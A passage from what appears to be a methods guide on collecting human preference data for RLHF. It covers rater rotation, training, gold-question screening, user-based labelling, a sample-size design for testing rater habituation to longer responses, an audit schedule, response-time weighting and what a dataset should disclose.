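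Rotation limits how long anyone stays on the work. The case for it is inferred from the general worry about habituation, and its effect depends heavily on what raters do in between. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises the possibility that raters who move between safety labelling and preference work carry the strain of one into the other. Rotation could spread habits between projects in the same way, for example if a rater carries over a rule about citing sources.

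If a collector rotates raters, staggering the changes is more useful than replacing everyone at once. Suppose each rater serves for four months and the collector replaces a quarter of the pool every month. Raters in their first, second, third and fourth months then judge the same material at the same time, so the collector can compare them without mistaking the effect of a change in the prompts or the AI models for an effect of tenure.

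### Training

Training should match the raters' purpose. Raters who apply the developer's standard need worked examples of it, in which the better response is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter. Raters who check facts need practice in finding errors. Raters who speak for a community need little training beyond how to use the tool, because examples of "good" choices would teach them the developer's opinion. Community Alignment, for instance, instructed its raters to give their own opinions instead of following an outside rubric.

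Experienced raters also need training each time the rules change, and an announcement is probably not enough. The collector can give them a few pairs for which the preferred response differs under the old and new rules, explain the expected choices, and test them later on different pairs.

### Approval thresholds and entry tests

Approval thresholds tend to favour experienced workers. On a platform that calculates ratings from the first task, a newcomer with one rejection in 20 tasks has a 95% rating and fails a 98% threshold, while someone with 5,000 tasks can have 100 rejections and still pass. Ratings reveal little about judgment, so a modest threshold followed by a short paid test of the actual work seems fairer and more informative.

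A screening test can fail if a visible clue gives away the answers. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (Naderi and Cutler, 2025) asked people to compare original videos with processed copies and used gold questions to screen them. The researchers then invited back 26 workers whose earlier ratings had looked suspicious. Fifteen passed the original questions, and passed again when the researchers swapped the two videos or renamed the files. They failed only when the researchers made the worse video the larger file, so they had apparently been judging by file size.

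Screening with the flawed questions did harm. One set of videos had such light compression that they should have looked the same as the originals, which would be a rating of 0 on a scale from −3 to +3. Without any gold questions, the average was −1.60. With the original gold questions it was −1.92, and with questions that removed the file-size clue it was −0.09. (The original questions did correct an error in the ratings of uncompressed copies, so they weren't useless.)

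These workers judged videos, but an entry test in which the longer response is usually correct has the same flaw. The shorter response should therefore be correct in half the gold pairs, and confident tone and formatting should be balanced in the same way.

### Users as raters

A company with a popular chatbot could ask its users some questions instead of paying raters to answer them. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Users know what they meant by their own question and may know the subject better than a contractor. But nobody pays them to read carefully, and the company can't plant gold questions among prompts that users write themselves.

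Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way around this. The company generates the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other, and watches how often each user picks the stronger model's response. If careful users pick it with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks it with probability

$$P(\text{stronger}) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

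Attentiveness, $\eta$, runs from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for a careful user. If $\mu$ is 0.74, a careful user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, a random clicker 50%, and someone halfway between 62%. The company has to estimate $\mu$ separately, from a few dozen pairs that its own staff have judged. Otherwise it couldn't tell a careful user when $\mu = 0.6$ from an inattentive one with $\eta = 0.2$ when $\mu = 1$, since both would pick the stronger model 60% of the time.

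Cai and Li tested the idea with 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each, using a reward model to generate the choices a careful user would make. They then trained a language model directly on the choices. Keeping only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against its untrained version by 1 to 6 percentage points in their four main comparisons. The filter did not improve the win rate when the two responses came from equally good models, because careful and careless users then look the same.

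All the users were simulated, and they either judged well or clicked at random, so none of them took shortcuts as real people might. If the stronger model also writes the longer response in 80% of pairs, a user who always picks the longer one will choose the stronger model 80% of the time and look more attentive than a careful user. A user with unusual needs who sincerely prefers the weaker model's plain answers will look careless. The method is better suited to removing random clicks than to detecting habits like always picking the longer response, and it conflicts with the aim of representing a varied public.

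### A direct test of habituation

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, lists among its open questions how repetitive labelling shifts a rater's preferences. A collector with both new and veteran raters can begin to answer this for preferences about length by giving both groups the same pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair contain the same facts and advice but one uses more words. The instructions should say that extra words alone are no advantage, and raters should have to choose one response.

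Suppose newcomers choose the longer response 50% of the time and the collector wants to be able to detect a rate of 60% among veterans. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5)}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 385 \text{ judgments}$$

The starting rate makes little difference to the number of judgments needed. Raters in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose the padded response only about a third of the time, and detecting a rise of 10 percentage points from that rate would take about 370 judgments.

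This formula treats every judgment as if it came from a different person. In practice each rater will judge several pairs, and judgments by the same person resemble one another. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the share of all the variation in judgments that comes from lasting differences between raters. With $m$ judgments per rater, the collector has to multiply the sample by the design effect:

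$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$$

for 20 judgments each and a correlation of 0.1. The group then needs 385 × 2.9, or about 1,117 judgments, which means 56 raters. The next table shows how many raters each group needs under other assumptions.

| Judgments per rater | $\rho = 0.05$ | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 74 | 108 |
| 20 | 38 | 56 | 93 |
| 40 | 29 | 48 | 85 |

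Extra judgments from the same people soon add little. Going from 20 to 40 each doubles the work per rater but only reduces the number of raters needed from 56 to 48. These figures assume a correlation of 0.1, and a small pilot would give a better value. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies the same correction to groups of raters who share working conditions, and notes that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters. Smaller effects require many more raters. Detecting 55% against 50% takes about 227 per group, which is more than many projects have.

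Both groups should judge the pairs in the same weeks, mixed in with ordinary work. Even then, selection could create a difference between the groups or hide one.

Following newcomers over time controls for differences between people, because each rater's later choices are compared with their own earlier ones. But other things besides experience also change in the meantime. The only good way to separate their effects from those of experience is to randomly assign raters to do more or less comparison work, as in the 500-comparison trial described earlier, and to test both groups before and after.

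Suppose raters with a heavy workload and raters with a light one both start out choosing the longer response 50% of the time. Three months later, the heavy group chooses it 60% of the time and the light group 56%. A collector who looked only at the heavy group would attribute the whole 10-point rise to experience. But the light group also rose by 6 points, perhaps because new AI models had made everyone used to longer responses, so the extra work accounts for only 4 points.

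To give the light group a reason to stay as well, the collector could offer its members the same number of paid hours on other work, such as transcription. The groups would then differ in how much they practice comparing responses, but not in income. Raters who quit should still take the final test, and the collector should count them in the group to which they were first assigned. If heavy work does produce a shift, a further trial could give feedback to only some raters, to test whether the shift comes from reviewers or develops without them.

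### The audit schedule

Outside a formal experiment, a collector can build the checks into ordinary work. The schedule below would suit a project with at least 50 raters. Its thresholds are starting points to adjust based on a pilot.

| When | What to do | Result that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Before a rater's first task | Record earlier work and give 20 length-only pairs | None yet, because this is the baseline |
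| At every judgment | Save the rater's identifier, date, time taken, choice, display order, response lengths, AI models and version of the instructions | A rater reaches the cap |
| Every week | Insert hidden repeats and balanced gold pairs | Agreement near 50% on repeats of easy pairs |
| Every month | Give new probe pairs to everyone, including recent recruits | The pool's average moves by more than 5 points |
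| When instructions change | Add pairs on which the old and new rules disagree | Veterans keep following the old rule |

The monthly threshold comes from the same arithmetic as the experiment. With 50 raters, 20 pairs each and a correlation of 0.1, the pool's average has a margin of error of about 5 points. A single rater's result is far less certain. A rater with no preference for length will still choose the longer response in at least 15 of 20 pairs about 2% of the time, so a pool of 50 would produce roughly one false alarm a month.

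The collector should also log factors that could explain a shift in raters' judgments. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests logging session length, gaps between judgments, assignment history and recent exposure to distressing prompts. It also recommends checking for sudden changes around new instructions, new model versions and changes in a vendor's policy. If the judgments of newcomers and veterans both shift in the week a new model is introduced, experience is an unlikely cause.

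When many raters start to judge in the same new way, or experienced raters keep applying an old rule, the collector should rewrite the instructions and add examples in which the raters' shortcut gives the wrong answer. Removing raters would be unfair, since they may have learned the habit from the project, and their replacements would learn it too.

It is appropriate to remove a rater who, after feedback and a second set of probe pairs, still fails pairs in which one response has an obvious, decisive error. Working quickly for a month or having unusual taste isn't enough. The rater should be able to see the reason and appeal, and should still receive pay for honest work. In projects that represent a public, disagreement with other raters should never be grounds for removal.

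Reweighting existing labels helps less than one might hope. In the main example of the previous section, 70% of labels came from habituated raters, and the reward model scored the better response 0.20 below the worse one. Counting those raters' labels at half weight would reduce their share to 54%, but the better response would still score about 0.04 lower. It would score higher only if the weight were below 0.43. The collector also has to know which raters are habituated. Buying new labels for pairs where the longer response seems worse may cost less than a wrong correction.

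A collector needs a second, hidden set of gold pairs to tell whether screening improved the data or only selected people who pass that particular screen. Naderi and Cutler used one set of gold questions to reject bad submissions and a hidden set to measure the accuracy of the rest. With their improved questions, they rejected 38.8% of submissions, and participants whose submissions were accepted passed the hidden questions 97.5% of the time.

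The other precaution is to have people choose the gold pairs. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) used pairs on which a reward model was more than 99.99% certain, and gave each Prolific participant two of them among nine tasks. This method takes little effort and probably finds many clear cases. But if the reward model has learned to favour length, it may be most certain about pairs where it prefers the longer response, and raters who habitually choose the longer response would then pass the check.

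### What response times can add

The schedule records how long each choice took, and a developer can use those times in training. Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to teach a reward model which response raters prefer and how strongly. People tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. But some people read faster than others, so the method compares each time only with other times from the same rater.

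Suppose one rater made three choices in 20, 45 and 90 seconds. ResponseRank treats the 20-second choice as the strongest preference and the 90-second choice as the weakest. If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the reward model's score gaps between the preferred and rejected responses in that order, the model gives the ranking this probability:

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+1} \times \frac{e^{s_3}}{e^{s_3}+1}$$

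Training raises this probability, which pushes the gaps into the same order as the times. The 1 in each denominator represents a fixed gap of zero at the bottom of the ranking, so training also penalizes scoring a rejected response above the preferred one. With a single comparison, only the last fraction remains, which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula.

In simulations, ResponseRank matched the standard method with 61–83% of the data. But real response times from MultiPref weren't a useful guide to preference strength, even when Kaufmann and colleagues grouped choices by rater and text length. They suspect that the extra ratings and written reasons MultiPref required made the times less informative. Agreement among the four raters of each pair was a much better measure of strength. Using it raised the score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over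 the Bradley–Terry baseline.

Nobody seems to have tested the method on habituated raters. If a rater picks the longer response in 10 seconds when bored but spends a minute when reading properly, the method would rank their shortcuts as their strongest preferences. Practice causes a similar problem because it makes a rater's later choices faster, whatever they think of the responses. Comparing times only within the same session or week would help with this, and Kaufmann and colleagues mention sessions as one possible grouping. Agreement between raters can also mislead, since raters who share a shortcut will agree.

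Response times are safer to use as a clue in an audit than as a training signal. A collector can check whether a rater picks the longer response more often in quick choices than in slow ones. On ordinary pairs, a rater may choose quickly because the better response is obvious, but this is much less likely when the responses differ only in length.

### What a dataset should disclose

Someone who buys or downloads a dataset can repeat few of these checks unless the collector publishes the necessary records. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document their training, found that Google's reports on its early Gemini models gave no details of how Google trained or screened raters. The reports also left out how much preference data the company collected and whether it filtered any.

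Other projects show that disclosure is practical. The Community Alignment paper prints the exact instructions and the distribution of conversations per rater. *HelpSteer3-Preference* names its two vendors, describes how one of them sets pay, and says that both took measures to stop raters from using language models. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports removing 151 of 972 judgments because of missing responses, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

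Privacy sets some limits, because exact dates and detailed work histories could identify a person. Random identifiers, the order of each rater's judgments and broad bands of tenure would be enough for most purposes. A dataset should come with:

- the purpose of the raters, and every version of their instructions with its dates
- where the raters came from, the entry requirements, and how the project paid them
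- the number of raters, the effective number, and the largest individual shares, broken down by language and subject
- a random identifier for each rater, with the order of the judgments and the rater's tenure at the time
- what raters said about earlier work comparing AI responses
- results on probe pairs and hidden repeats, separately for newcomers and veterans
- the rules on AI use and any signs that raters broke them
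- which judgments the collector removed or reweighted, and why, with the original labels where possible
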